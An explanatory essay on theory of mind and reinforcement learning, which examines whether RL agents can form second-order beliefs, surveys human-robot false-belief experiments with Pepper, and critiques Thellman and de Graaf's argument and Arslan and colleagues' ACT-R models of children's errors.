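# Can reinforcement-learning agents hold beliefs about other agents' beliefs?

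## What is a second-order belief, and what does a reinforcement-learning agent learn?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and language models. A second-order belief is a belief about another agent's mental state, for example Ben's belief that Ann thinks the ball is under the red cup. Ann's own belief is a first-order belief because it is about the world.

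People attribute both first- and second-order beliefs to robots. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023), Thellman and de Graaf argued that robots form and act mainly on first-order beliefs and desires. They added that reinforcement learning may be unsuited to correcting a person who wrongly thinks a robot has seen through a trick. Their argument combines psychology and engineering, which use the word "belief" in senses that only partly overlap.

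### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behavior. Psychologists usually test it with a false-belief task, in which the respondent hears a story about someone whose belief differs from reality and then answers a question about it. The answer shows whose view the respondent is using.

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, tell such a story about a sister and brother, Ayla and Murat. Their mother gives chocolate to Murat but not to Ayla, who has been naughty. Murat eats some, puts the rest in a drawer and leaves to help his mother. Ayla, alone and upset, moves the chocolate to the toy box. When Murat comes back for his chocolate, he will look in the drawer, because he did not see Ayla move it. Most three-year-olds,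 asked where he will look, name the toy box, where the chocolate is. Children start to get this right at around four.

In a second-order version, Murat passes the window while Ayla is moving the chocolate and sees her, but she does not notice him. The experimenter asks, "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?" The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla does not know that Murat saw her move it. Children take another one to three years to answer this question correctly.

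With only two locations, though, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A child who ignores everyone's beliefs will answer "toy box" because the chocolate is there. A child who correctly works out Murat's belief, but doesn't consider Ayla's, will also answer "toy box" because Murat saw the chocolate go in. The experimenter therefore cannot tell whether a child who gives this answer has used any theory of mind.

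Hollebrandse and colleagues removed the ambiguity in 2008 by adding a third location, and Arslan and colleagues adopted the design to find out which wrong answer five-year-olds prefer. When Ayla and Murat are both out of the room, their mother comes in to clean, finds the chocolate in the toy box and puts it in the TV stand. A child who reports reality now answers "TV stand". One who reports Murat's belief answers "toy box", and one who reports what Ayla thinks Murat believes answers "drawer". (Ayla herself also thinks the chocolate is in the toy box. A child who gives her view of the chocolate, instead of her view of Murat, has still reported a first-order belief, so the answer still lands in the right category.)

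Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, define the whole series in one step. First-order beliefs are about the physical state of the world, and *n*th-order beliefs are about another agent's (*n*−1)th-order beliefs. Ayla's belief about Murat then looks like this:

Believes(Ayla, Believes(Murat, chocolate in drawer))

Ayla's belief is second-order because "Believes" appears twice. Dissing and Bolander deal almost entirely with beliefs. Thellman and de Graaf also count other mental states, and their example of a second-order state is a robot's understanding that a human wishes to deceive it. The robot's belief is about a wish, but it is still a belief about somebody's mind. The example arguably contains a further layer, since wishing to deceive a robot means wanting it to believe something false.

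### Counting the orders

When someone attributes a belief to another person, the order of their theory of mind is the order of the belief they attribute. Their own belief about that person is one order higher. Ayla holds a second-order belief about Murat, but she uses first-order theory of mind because she attributes a first-order belief to him. The child who answers "drawer" attributes that second-order belief to Ayla, and therefore uses second-order theory of mind.

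The same holds for robots. If a robot believes that a person wants to trick it, the robot has a second-order belief and is doing first-order theory of mind. Anyone who explains the robot's behaviour by that belief is doing second-order theory of mind. So a proof that a machine cannot do second-order theory of mind would not show that it cannot hold second-order beliefs, because first-order theory of mind is enough for those.

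An agent can also model beliefs one order higher. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that models what its human teacher thinks the learner knows. The teacher's belief is second-order, so modeling it is second-order theory of mind, which is also what Callaghan and colleagues call it.

Other papers count orders differently. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count the respondent's own mental state as the first order and the respondent's inference about someone else as the second. The sixth-order statements in their test are therefore fifth-order theory of mind by Arslan and colleagues' count. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) measure "depth of mentalizing" from −1, where an agent considers only its own policy. At depth 0 the agent also models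 its partner, and at depth 1 it models the partner's beliefs about the agent. The table compares the three counts. The match with depth of mentalizing is approximate because Wagner and colleagues define it for two agents who are modelling each other.

| What the respondent reports | Answer in the story | Order of theory of mind | Order in Street and colleagues | Depth in Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
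| Where the chocolate is | TV stand | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Where Murat thinks it is | Toy box | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is | Drawer | 2 | 3 | 1 |

It is easy to make mistakes when converting between numbering schemes for orders of belief. Street and colleagues equate another team's orders 0 to 4 with their own orders 2 to 5, which matches five orders to only four. By the rule in their footnote, the other team's orders should correspond to orders 1 to 5.

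### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

In a simple example, a robot sits across a table from a person, with a ball hidden under either a red cup or a blue cup. At each step the robot receives an observation, here a camera image, and takes an action, such as lifting a cup or waiting. It then gets a reward, say 1 if it uncovers the ball and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Nobody tells the robot which cup to lift. It tries different actions, and training changes the policy to make those that led to reward more likely.

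Rewards often come late, so the agent needs a way to judge a state before they arrive. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the case of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86.

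The agent learns values by correcting its own guesses. Each time it moves from a state *s* to a state *s′* and collects a reward *r*, it applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old guess and a slightly better-informed one, and η is a small step size. Suppose the guess for *s* is 0.5, the guess for *s′* is 0.9, and no reward has arrived. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the new guess for *s* is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.54. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the rewards to the situations that lead to them.

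An agent cannot choose an action from state values alone, so many methods learn a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest value. Others directly adjust the policy's parameters to raise expected reward, and many combine the two approaches.

These methods are model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen next. A model-based agent learns to predict which state and reward will follow each action, then plans by simulating actions in its model. It treats the person across the table as part of the environment. Its model may predict quite accurately that the person will reach for the blue cup, yet contain no variable for what the person thinks is under it. An account of the agent that includes only its goals and its beliefs about the world, with no variable for what others believe, is a first-order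 belief-desire model.

The learning rules don't refer to other agents' minds, but they allow an agent to learn about them. A neural network can pick up any regularity that helps it collect reward, and this sometimes includes what other agents believe.

### What "belief" means in a POMDP

If each observation reveals everything relevant about the state of the world, the agent faces a Markov decision process (MDP). Usually observations leave something out, as when a ball is hidden under a cup and the agent's camera shows only the cups. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

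Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the problem with a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. If the robot responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, so it needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which keeps a running summary of the past, and a policy, which chooses actions based on that summary. The summary is called the belief state, and it is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world.

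Their worked example has four cells in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical to the agent. The agent can move east or west. Each move works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4, so its initial belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

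The agent moves east. Before it looks, the arithmetic gives (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300), since an agent in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal and one in cell 4 would probably have stayed against the wall. Then it looks and does not see the goal. That rules out cell 3, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 leaves (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent has seen the same blank cell every time, and it has still learned a good deal about where it is. The general rule is

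b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing *o* on arrival. The division rescales the probabilities. An agent that computes its belief state correctly needs no other record of its past, because further details would not help it earn more reward.

This differs from the everyday sense of "belief". Murat believes that the chocolate is in the toy box, a single claim that is either true or false. Together with his wish for chocolate, it explains where he goes. The agent in the four cells instead spreads probability across the cells, with 0.736 on cell 4. Whether this amounts to believing that it is in cell 4 depends on a threshold that is not part of the mathematics. A POMDP belief also covers all the states on the designer's list, and only those.

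The list of hidden states therefore determines the order of the belief. If the hidden state of the cup game is only the position of the ball, the robot's belief is first-order, however the robot computes it. Adding a yes-or-no variable for whether the person is trying to trick the robot makes the belief second-order, at least in Thellman and de Graaf's broad sense, and the equation stays the same. Adding the person's own beliefs is harder, because each hidden state then contains a probability distribution. The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, is a framework for such nested beliefs.

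Most trained agents do not compute a belief state. Murphy calls exact computation "wildly intractable" for most problems, so engineers give the policy the last few observations or use a recurrent network. A recurrent network carries an array of numbers, called a hidden state, from one step to the next. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, recurrent policies often work well but typically do not plan to gather information, because they have no explicit notion of belief or uncertainty. Information gathering can still emerge from meta-learning, in which the agent trains on many related tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one.

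A hidden state may nonetheless come to resemble a belief. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-values and measured how much information their hidden states shared with the correct POMDP beliefs. During training, this shared information increased for variables that mattered to the task and decreased for irrelevant ones. Agents whose hidden states shared more information with the correct beliefs also received more reward. However, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that ordinary meta-reinforcement learning does not produce the equivalent of an optimal belief state, and that adding modules trained to make predictions brings the result closer to one. Designers can also build a belief into the network. *Belief-State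 RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque hidden state with one quantity for what the agent believes and another for how certain it is.

This work is about first-order beliefs. Lambrechts found that training keeps information that matters for reward and discards the rest, which suggests that a network would track another agent's beliefs only where its own reward depends on them.

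### Behaviour, representation and explanation

"Can the agent hold second-order beliefs?" covers three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

An agent may behave as if it had such beliefs when it has only learned a shortcut. If a person moves the ball from the blue cup to the red cup while the robot is looking away, and the robot then lifts the red cup, an onlooker might conclude that it worked out the trick. But a robot that had only learned to lift whichever cup has shifted since the last image would do the same. An experimenter therefore needs a case where the shortcut and the belief lead to different actions, much as the TV stand separates the children's errors. Failure is also ambiguous. Wagner and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to reason about another mind, and how deeply, from the reasoning itself. Someone asked what Ayla thinks Murat will do can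 tell from the question that this reasoning is needed, and how deep it should go. A robot at a table gets no such hint, so it may fail even if it is capable of the reasoning.

An agent represents second-order beliefs only if something inside it varies with what another agent believes or intends, and its actions depend on that internal state. Researchers often look for such a state with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether some fact can be read from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to show that the policy uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

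Thellman and de Graaf are mainly concerned with whether an agent can explain itself by second-order beliefs. Such an explanation cites what the agent believes about someone else's beliefs or intentions, as in "I lifted the red cup because I thought you were trying to trick me." A speech module could produce that sentence even if the robot had no such belief, and a robot that did have the belief might be unable to report it. Correcting people's misunderstandings is a separate demand. If a person asks whether the robot saw through the trick, the robot needs an accurate record of what drove its action to answer "No, I only saw that the cup had moved." To notice the misunderstanding unasked, it would have to work out that the person believes that the robot believes that the person meant to trick it. The robot would then be attributing a third-order belief to the person, one order above what Callaghan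 and colleagues' learner attributes to its teacher.

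## What do people assume a robot believes about them?

A robot has to explain itself in terms of second-order beliefs only if people think it has them. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 155 participants that tested whether people do. Researchers had often studied what people think robots want and know about the physical world, but rarely whether people think a robot has beliefs about human intentions.

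### The distraction experiment

Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, tracking a ball under one of two cups. Twice, a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Participants predicted whether the robot could still find the ball, and about 30 (19%) predicted that it could.

Thellman and colleagues took that prediction as a sign that those participants attributed a second-order belief to the robot. A robot that relies only on what it has seen will choose the cup where it last saw the ball. It could do better if it realised that the person was distracting it in order to move the ball, because with two cups the ball must then be under the other one. So anyone who expects the robot to succeed may be assuming that it has seen through the trick. (This works only if the robot saw the ball again between the two moves. Otherwise the second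 move would have put the ball back where the robot remembered it.)

Participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot. Thellman and de Graaf, who had described the experiment in 2023, called the game a negotiation over how to divide resources. Participants who had predicted that the robot would see through the deception were less willing to accept unfair offers from it. Perhaps an unfair offer seems more deliberate when people think the robot understands what they intend. But participants' own predictions determined their groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how wary they were of robots in general.

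Thellman and colleagues call the attribution implicit because participants could make the prediction without saying anything about the robot's mind. An explicit attribution is a direct judgement of how well the robot reasons about people. Participants who predicted success played the game differently from the others, but their explicit judgements of the robot's second-order reasoning did not differ. Seeing the robot find the ball changed participants' explicit judgements but not how they played.

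*The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022) describes a similar split in earlier research. People's automatic responses to robots resembled their responses to humans, and most of the differences appeared when researchers asked directly whether a robot had a mind. Questionnaires may therefore predict poorly who will treat a robot as if it understood them.

The 2023 description is looser on this point. Thellman and de Graaf wrote that 19% of participants "attributed the robot's behavior to a second-order belief" about being deceived. According to the 2024 version, participants predicted what the robot would do, and the second-order belief was the researchers' interpretation, since a prediction doesn't include a reason. The 2023 wording sounds as though participants had watched the robot act and then explained its behavior by what it believed. Thellman and de Graaf also did not mention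 that these participants' explicit judgements were no different, the finding that most complicates their claim.

### Other reasons to predict that the robot would succeed

Someone might expect Pepper to find the ball because they think it saw or heard the move. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I see?*, studied what people assume about Pepper's senses. This is a separate study, though it also had 155 participants. In their videos, an experimenter drew a curtain in front of Pepper and silently moved a ball from one basket to another. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants glanced at before the robot pointed. A glance at the arm on the side of the new basket suggested the participant thought Pepper had seen the move.

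With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 participants who glanced at either arm expected Pepper to point to the old basket. The other two (15%) expected it to find the ball, which is close to the 19% in the distraction experiment, although 13 people are far too few for a firm comparison. With a transparent curtain, six of ten expected Pepper to find the ball. Participants seemed unsure whether the robot could see through the transparent curtain as a human can.

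In another version the curtain was opaque, but the containers made distinctive sounds when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. Thellman and Ziemke reported that all eight participants who glanced at an arm looked at the left one. They concluded that people assumed Pepper could hear the move, which would help explain the 19%. However, they had earlier defined a look to the left as a sign that the participant thought the robot could *not* hear. Either the reported direction or the definition must be a mistake, so the result is hard to use.

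People also revise their assumptions about a robot's senses quickly. Thellman and Ziemke had some participants repeatedly watch Pepper find the ball despite the opaque curtain, and others watch it fail despite the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, and stayed around 70% after that. A person who sees the robot find the ball after a distraction might likewise conclude that its senses are better than they thought. A robot with a second camera could find the ball without second-order reasoning, though Thellman and colleagues describe finding it as a demonstration of such reasoning.

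Participants may also have failed to set aside their own knowledge, since they had watched the ball move. In *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2020) gave adults the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away. Like the chocolate story, it tests whether people can track a false belief. The character with the false belief was a robot, and some adults failed. An adult who fails by naming the object's true location makes the same prediction as one who thinks the robot has seen through a trick.

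Or people may expect a robot to follow a simple rule, such as trying the other cup after every interruption, particularly if it has already lost the ball once that way. Some participants may also have guessed. If 38% had chosen at random between success and failure, half of those, or 19% of all participants, would have chosen success.

A third cup would help separate these explanations, as the third location did in the chocolate story. Suppose the person moves the ball from the blue cup to the red cup, and there is also an empty green cup. A robot that only suspects a trick knows to avoid the blue cup, but not which of the others to lift. A robot that saw or heard the move will lift the red one. Participants who expect the robot to go straight to the red cup either think it perceived the move or are reporting what they themselves know. Those who expect it to avoid the blue cup and guess between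 the other two are more likely to think it suspects a trick.

The explicit judgements give some reason to doubt that most of the 19% had a second-order belief in mind. If they had expected success because they thought the robot understood the trick, they should have thought more highly of its understanding of people. Thellman and colleagues attribute the gap to a complex interaction between implicit and explicit processes. They may be right, but a participant who thought the robot had seen the ball move would give the same answers. The effect on the game is harder to explain away, because random guessing would not produce it.

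### What makes a robot seem to understand people

Cimafonte, D'Errico and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Variability and Mental State Attribution*, used a task in which the robot states its view of another mind, so observers don't have to infer it from a choice of cup. They inverted the Sally-Anne task by giving Pepper the role of Anne, while a human researcher played Sally. An experimenter moved a ball while Sally was either out of the room or watching, and Pepper then predicted where she would search. To predict correctly when Sally has been away, the robot needs a second-order belief that she thinks the ball is still in its old place.

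Observers watched recordings of two versions of the Pepper robot, one with a monotone voice and stiff movements and the other with a lively voice and fluid gestures. They tended to credit the expressive version with more advanced theory of mind. Voice and gesture don't show whether a robot can work out what another person believes, so observers based their judgments partly on the robot's manner.

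In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to watch a small humanoid robot called NAO either pass or fail the Sally-Anne task. According to Finkel and Krämer, who review this work, people who saw the robot pass rated its social intelligence significantly higher than those who saw it fail.

It is less clear that such impressions change what people do. Finkel and Krämer ran a laboratory experiment with 200 participants and Pepper. They described the robot to some participants as a stimulus-response machine, to others as having goals but no grasp of other minds, and to the rest as understanding that people have beliefs. Participants then had to predict the robot's answers in three picture stories, and could not continue until their predictions matched the description they had been given. Pepper then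 asked each participant about a friend or relative and recommended gift vouchers.

The three descriptions made no significant difference to how credible participants found the robot or whether they would buy the vouchers. Participants could also give up points in a quiz to get hints from Pepper. Of about 67 people in each group, 36 did so with the stimulus-response robot, 50 with the robot that had only goals, and 45 with the one that understood beliefs. Finkel and Krämer report no significant effect here either, though participants did rate the robot with theory of mind as more empathic. This fits the distraction experiment, where a change in explicit judgements had no effect on the game. However, in an earlier experiment that Finkel and Krämer review, people who disagreed with a robot changed their minds more often if it had shown theory of mind.

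Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people solve a task with a robot in person. The robot detected and corrected the false beliefs of some participants, but with others it followed their mistaken instructions. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot, how warm or competent they found it, or which mental states they attributed to it. Pepper's livelier voice and gestures had led people to credit it with more theory of mind, but correcting people's false beliefs had no such effect here. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that people may underestimate a robot that tracks their beliefs as well as overestimate one that does not.

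### The 2023 argument

Thellman and de Graaf used the distraction experiment to raise a wider problem for explainable robotics, the effort to build robots whose decisions people can understand. They had previously proposed that robots should explain their actions as people do, by citing beliefs and desires. People interpret robots in those terms anyway, and those who get a robot's mind wrong may blame it unfairly, trust it too much or work with it badly. Thellman and de Graaf presented the argument in a four-page paper for a workshop on explainable robotics in 2023, and offered it to open a discussion. It has four premises:

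1. People attribute second-order beliefs to robots, and this affects how they treat them.
2. Robots form and act mainly on first-order beliefs and desires.
3. Explainable robotics relies mainly on reinforcement learning.
4. Reinforcement-learning models may be unable to deal with people's mistakes about a robot's second-order beliefs.

They conclude that robots based on reinforcement learning might be unable to give the explanations people need, whether people ask for them or the robots have to offer them unprompted.

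Only the claim that people attribute second-order beliefs rests on the authors' own data. At most 19% of participants made such an attribution, so if robots have only first-order beliefs, most participants had no such mistake to correct. The minority still matters because those participants treated the robot differently. A robot that could correct them would first have to identify them.

How mistaken they were also depends on what "attribute" means. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke) found considerable diversity in how researchers describe and study such attribution. A person may think that a robot literally has beliefs, or may talk about its beliefs as people talk about what Donald Duck thinks. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers whether robots have genuine thoughts and intentions. Forty-seven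 said that today's robots do not, 16 said they did not know, and three said that they do. Twelve said that robots, including future ones, could have them in principle. If most people hold such views, many of those who predict a robot's behaviour from its beliefs may be treating those beliefs as a useful fiction. The fiction can still lead them to a wrong prediction, but telling them that the robot has no real mind would not help, since they already think so.

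Thellman and de Graaf assert that robots "arguably" act mainly on first-order beliefs, but cite nothing for it. This was a reasonable description of most robots at the time. Finkel and Krämer had written a year earlier that most social robots could not infer what their users think. But there were exceptions. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, traces attempts to give robots a theory of mind back to 2002 and lists applications in dialogue and teamwork. More recently, Hellou and colleagues tested such a robot, and Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* that a robot which considers people's desires and beliefs is more transparent and causes fewer misunderstandings. So robots can have second-order beliefs if engineers build them in, but this doesn't show whether training on reward alone can produce them.

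Thellman and de Graaf cite a 2021 review by Wells and Bednarz for the claim that explainable robotics relies mainly on reinforcement learning. That review is about explainability in reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much of explainable robotics uses other methods. The claim is also ambiguous, because a robot might learn to act by reinforcement learning but explain itself through a separate, hand-programmed system. In that case, the limits of reinforcement learning would restrict what the robot believes, but not necessarily how well it can respond to a person who has misread it.

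Thellman and de Graaf add that reinforcement learning is mostly suitable for correcting people's mistakes about a robot's first-order beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke's results suggest some caution here too. Before each trial, they told one group what Pepper could see or hear and told another group nothing. Informed participants predicted its behaviour correctly in 24 of 38 cases, against 16 of 36 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though the samples were small and the information did help when the curtain was opaque. If people keep their assumptions about what a robot can see after being told the facts, a true statement about its second-order beliefs may not persuade them either, however the robot arrives at it.

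Jung would question this aim. He argues that people often make sense of each other by responding and adjusting, without first inferring hidden mental states. The false-belief task doesn't capture this because it makes the respondent an uninvolved observer, as the distraction video did. Jung wants robots to learn policies for keeping an interaction going and repairing it when something goes wrong, and reinforcement learning is a natural way to do this. Such policies could prevent many misunderstandings before anyone needs an explanation. They help less when someone asks a robot whether it knew that they were tricking it, because the robot's answer can be true or false.

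Thellman and de Graaf base their remaining premise, that reinforcement learning cannot deal with second-order mistakes, on Arslan and colleagues' study of five-year-olds. The study compared two accounts of how children come to pass second-order false-belief tasks. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was instance-based learning, in which a learner stores past cases and reuses the most active one. Thellman and de Graaf applied the comparison to robots in a few sentences, writing that the reinforcement-learning model "seems helpless" when feedback comes with an explanation. Their argument gives no other reason to single out reinforcement learning.

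## Did a model of children's errors show that reinforcement learning cannot reach second order?

No model showed this, and the reinforcement-learning model built by Arslan and colleagues learned to answer the second-order question correctly every time. They preferred an instance-based model because of the mistakes each model made while learning, which they compared with the mistakes of five-year-olds. They wanted to explain why children who can work out where Murat, a character in a story, will look for his chocolate still can't say where Ayla, another character, thinks he will look, and they drew no conclusions about robots.

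### What the two models share

Both models run in ACT-R, a general computer simulation of human thinking (a "cognitive architecture") that researchers adapt to particular tasks. ACT-R stores facts as small records called chunks, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and skills as IF-THEN rules. Each rule has a utility, which is a running estimate of how much reward it brings. ACT-R finds the rules that fit the current goal, adds some random noise to their utilities, and runs the rule with the highest result. Many of ACT-R's settings have default values from earlier experiments, such as 200 milliseconds to press a key after deciding to. Arslan and colleagues kept the defaults where they existed, because a modeller who adjusts enough settings can fit almost any data.

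Each model starts with five facts from the chocolate story in memory, each marked with a time. Three are the moves of the chocolate, and the other two are that Murat saw Ayla make the second move and that she did not see him.

The models also include some general knowledge: seeing leads to knowing, people look for things where they last saw them, and other people reason "like me".

The zero-order strategy finds the chocolate's latest location and returns "TV stand". The first-order strategy checks whether Murat saw the chocolate being moved there. He did not, so the strategy goes back to the last move he saw and returns "toy box". The second-order strategy also checks whether Ayla saw Murat watching her. She did not, so the strategy goes back to when Murat put the chocolate away himself and returns "drawer".

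The researchers wrote the rules for all three strategies by hand, and a model that selects the second-order strategy always carries it out correctly. The models therefore learn only which strategy to use.

### Learning by reward

In the reinforcement-learning model, the zero-order strategy starts with a utility of 100, the first-order strategy with 25 and the second-order strategy with 5. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects an assumption that young children have the most practice at describing reality and the least at second-order reasoning. After a strategy's *n*th use, the model updates its utility:

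U(n) = U(n−1) + α [R(n) − U(n−1)]

R is the reward and α is the learning rate. The rule resembles the value update for reinforcement-learning agents, without the term for the next state. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 20. Hiatt and Trafton, in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*, give ACT-R's default learning rate as 0.2, so each wrong answer removes a fifth of the strategy's utility. (ACT-R also subtracts a little from each reward for the time that has passed. The calculation below leaves this out.)

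The model begins with zero-order answers, which are all wrong. Each failure lowers the utility of that strategy by a fifth, taking it from 100 to 26.2 after six failures. The first-order strategy is still at 25 because the model has not used it. Until this point the gap between the two was too wide for noise to matter, but it is now only 1.2, and with a noise setting of 3 the choice is almost random.

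Suppose the model picks the zero-order strategy once more. The strategy fails and drops to 21.0, which puts the first-order strategy ahead. The model now probably picks the first-order strategy, which also fails and drops to 20. The model is more likely to pick whichever strategy is ahead, but that strategy then fails and falls behind, so the two drop together and each gets about half the turns.

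After about 20 wrong answers, 13 zero-order and seven first-order, the utilities of both strategies are close to 5. The second-order strategy has been available from the start. Its first success raises its utility to 8 and its second to 10.4, while further failures lower the other two.

Arslan and colleagues simulated 100 "virtual children" who each repeated the task 100 times. Around the tenth repetition, the virtual children used the zero-order and first-order strategies about equally often. By about the 30th they used the second-order strategy 60% of the time, and by about the 50th they always used it. (The paper describes the even split as lasting *until* about the tenth repetition. With these starting utilities, though, the first few answers have to be zero-order, as the paper itself notes elsewhere.)

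### Learning by adding a level

The instance-based model stores its strategies as chunks in memory and uses whichever is most active. At first it has only the zero-order strategy, with a high activation of 6. After the feedback "Wrong", it attributes the strategy it has just used to someone in the story and stores the result as a new strategy. "Where the chocolate is" becomes "where Murat would say it is". If that fails too, the next strategy is "where Ayla would say that Murat would say it is".

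The model doesn't switch at once, because the old strategy is still more active. Each further failure stores the new strategy again, and ACT-R merges the copies into one stronger chunk. The activation of a chunk is

B = ln(n ÷ (1 − d)) − d ln L

where *n* is how many times the chunk has entered memory, L is its age and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. A strategy that the model has stored 10 times in 100 seconds has an activation of ln 20 − 0.5 ln 100, or about 0.69. At 20 times in 200 seconds, the figure is 1.04. If the model then neglects the strategy until it is 800 seconds old, its activation falls to 0.35. (The model also adds noise to these values.)

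In the simulations, the instance-based model gave 60% first-order and 40% zero-order answers around the 12th repetition. Around the 26th, its answers were evenly split between first-order and second-order. By about the 40th, it used the second-order strategy 80% of the time, and by about the 50th, it always did.

The two models therefore reach the same end point at about the same time. Before that, the instance-based model has a period when nearly all its mistakes are first-order, whereas the reinforcement-learning model keeps making both zero-order and first-order mistakes. Arslan and colleagues tested which pattern children's mistakes follow.

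### The test on 72 children

Seventy-nine Dutch children aged five and six, from a primary school in Groningen, each answered two second-order questions and got no feedback. Some questions came from stories like the one about the chocolate, and others from stories about people's plans. In one story about plans, Myrthe tells Ruben that she is going to buy chocolate-chip cookies at a bake sale. Their mother then tells Ruben that the sale has only apple pies, but Myrthe finds only muffins and buys those. The mailman later asks Myrthe what Ruben thinks she bought. The right answer is cookies, because Myrthe does not know what their mother told Ruben. "Apple pie" is a first-order answer, and "muffins" is a zero-order one.

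The researchers wanted to study mistakes, so they excluded the seven children who answered both questions correctly. The other 72 children got 17% of their answers right. Of their wrong answers, 65% were first-order, 29% were zero-order and 6% were "I don't know". Including the seven children would raise the share of correct answers to about 25% but would not change the breakdown of wrong answers.

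First-order mistakes were thus more than twice as common as zero-order ones, as the instance-based model had predicted. But the fit was not close. Arslan and colleagues say their instance-based model predicted no zero-order mistakes. Excluding "I don't know" answers, about 70% of the children's mistakes were first-order, which is closer to the reinforcement-learning model's 50% than to the instance-based model's 100%. The researchers suggest that distraction and limited working memory caused the zero-order answers. They may be right, but they could add such mistakes to either model.

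A bigger problem is that the reinforcement-learning model's prediction seems to depend on the starting utilities. Arslan and colleagues argue that changing them would not alter the prediction unless the second-order strategy started highest, which they consider implausible. But if the first-order strategy starts at 60 and the zero-order strategy at 25, the update rule lowers the first-order strategy's utility to 48, 38.4, 30.7 and 24.6. The model will then typically make about four first-order mistakes before it starts switching between strategies.

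Such a start would also suit these children better. They answered 81% of the first-order questions correctly in the chocolate-type stories and 93% in the stories about plans. According to the researchers, the reinforcement-learning model uses first-order reasoning on such questions only if that strategy has a higher utility than the zero-order strategy. A model of these children should therefore start with a higher utility for the first-order strategy. Each child answered only two second-order questions and received no feedback, so the utilities would have had no chance to change. The model would then have predicted mainly first-order mistakes, which is what the children made. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the starting values of 100, 25 and 5 than against reinforcement learning.

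Other studies differ on which mistakes children make. Hollebrandse and colleagues tested 35 American children with an average age of nearly seven and found 58% second-order answers, 32% first-order answers and no zero-order ones. In preliminary results from 2014, de Villiers and colleagues found about 60% zero-order answers and 20% first-order ones among five- and six-year-olds from low-income preschools. Arslan and colleagues point out that their own sample came mostly from upper-middle-class families, at a school with very high test scores. If background makes that much difference, the finding that five-year-olds make first-order mistakes applies only to some five-year-olds.

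The order of the questions may also have mattered. The experimenter asked where Murat will look just before asking where Ayla thinks Murat will look. A child who repeated the last answer would have given a first-order response without choosing any strategy. Arslan and colleagues reply that the children would probably have answered the same way if another question had come in between, but they did not test this. They also cite de Villiers and colleagues' results as evidence that a first-order question does not necessarily prime children in this way. This defence is weak because they have already attributed those results to the children's different background. Finally, they reply that earlier studies found children answering only the embedded part of such questions, "where will Murat look?". This would explain the first-order mistakes, but it could equally mean that the children had trouble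 with the grammar.

### Do explanations help?

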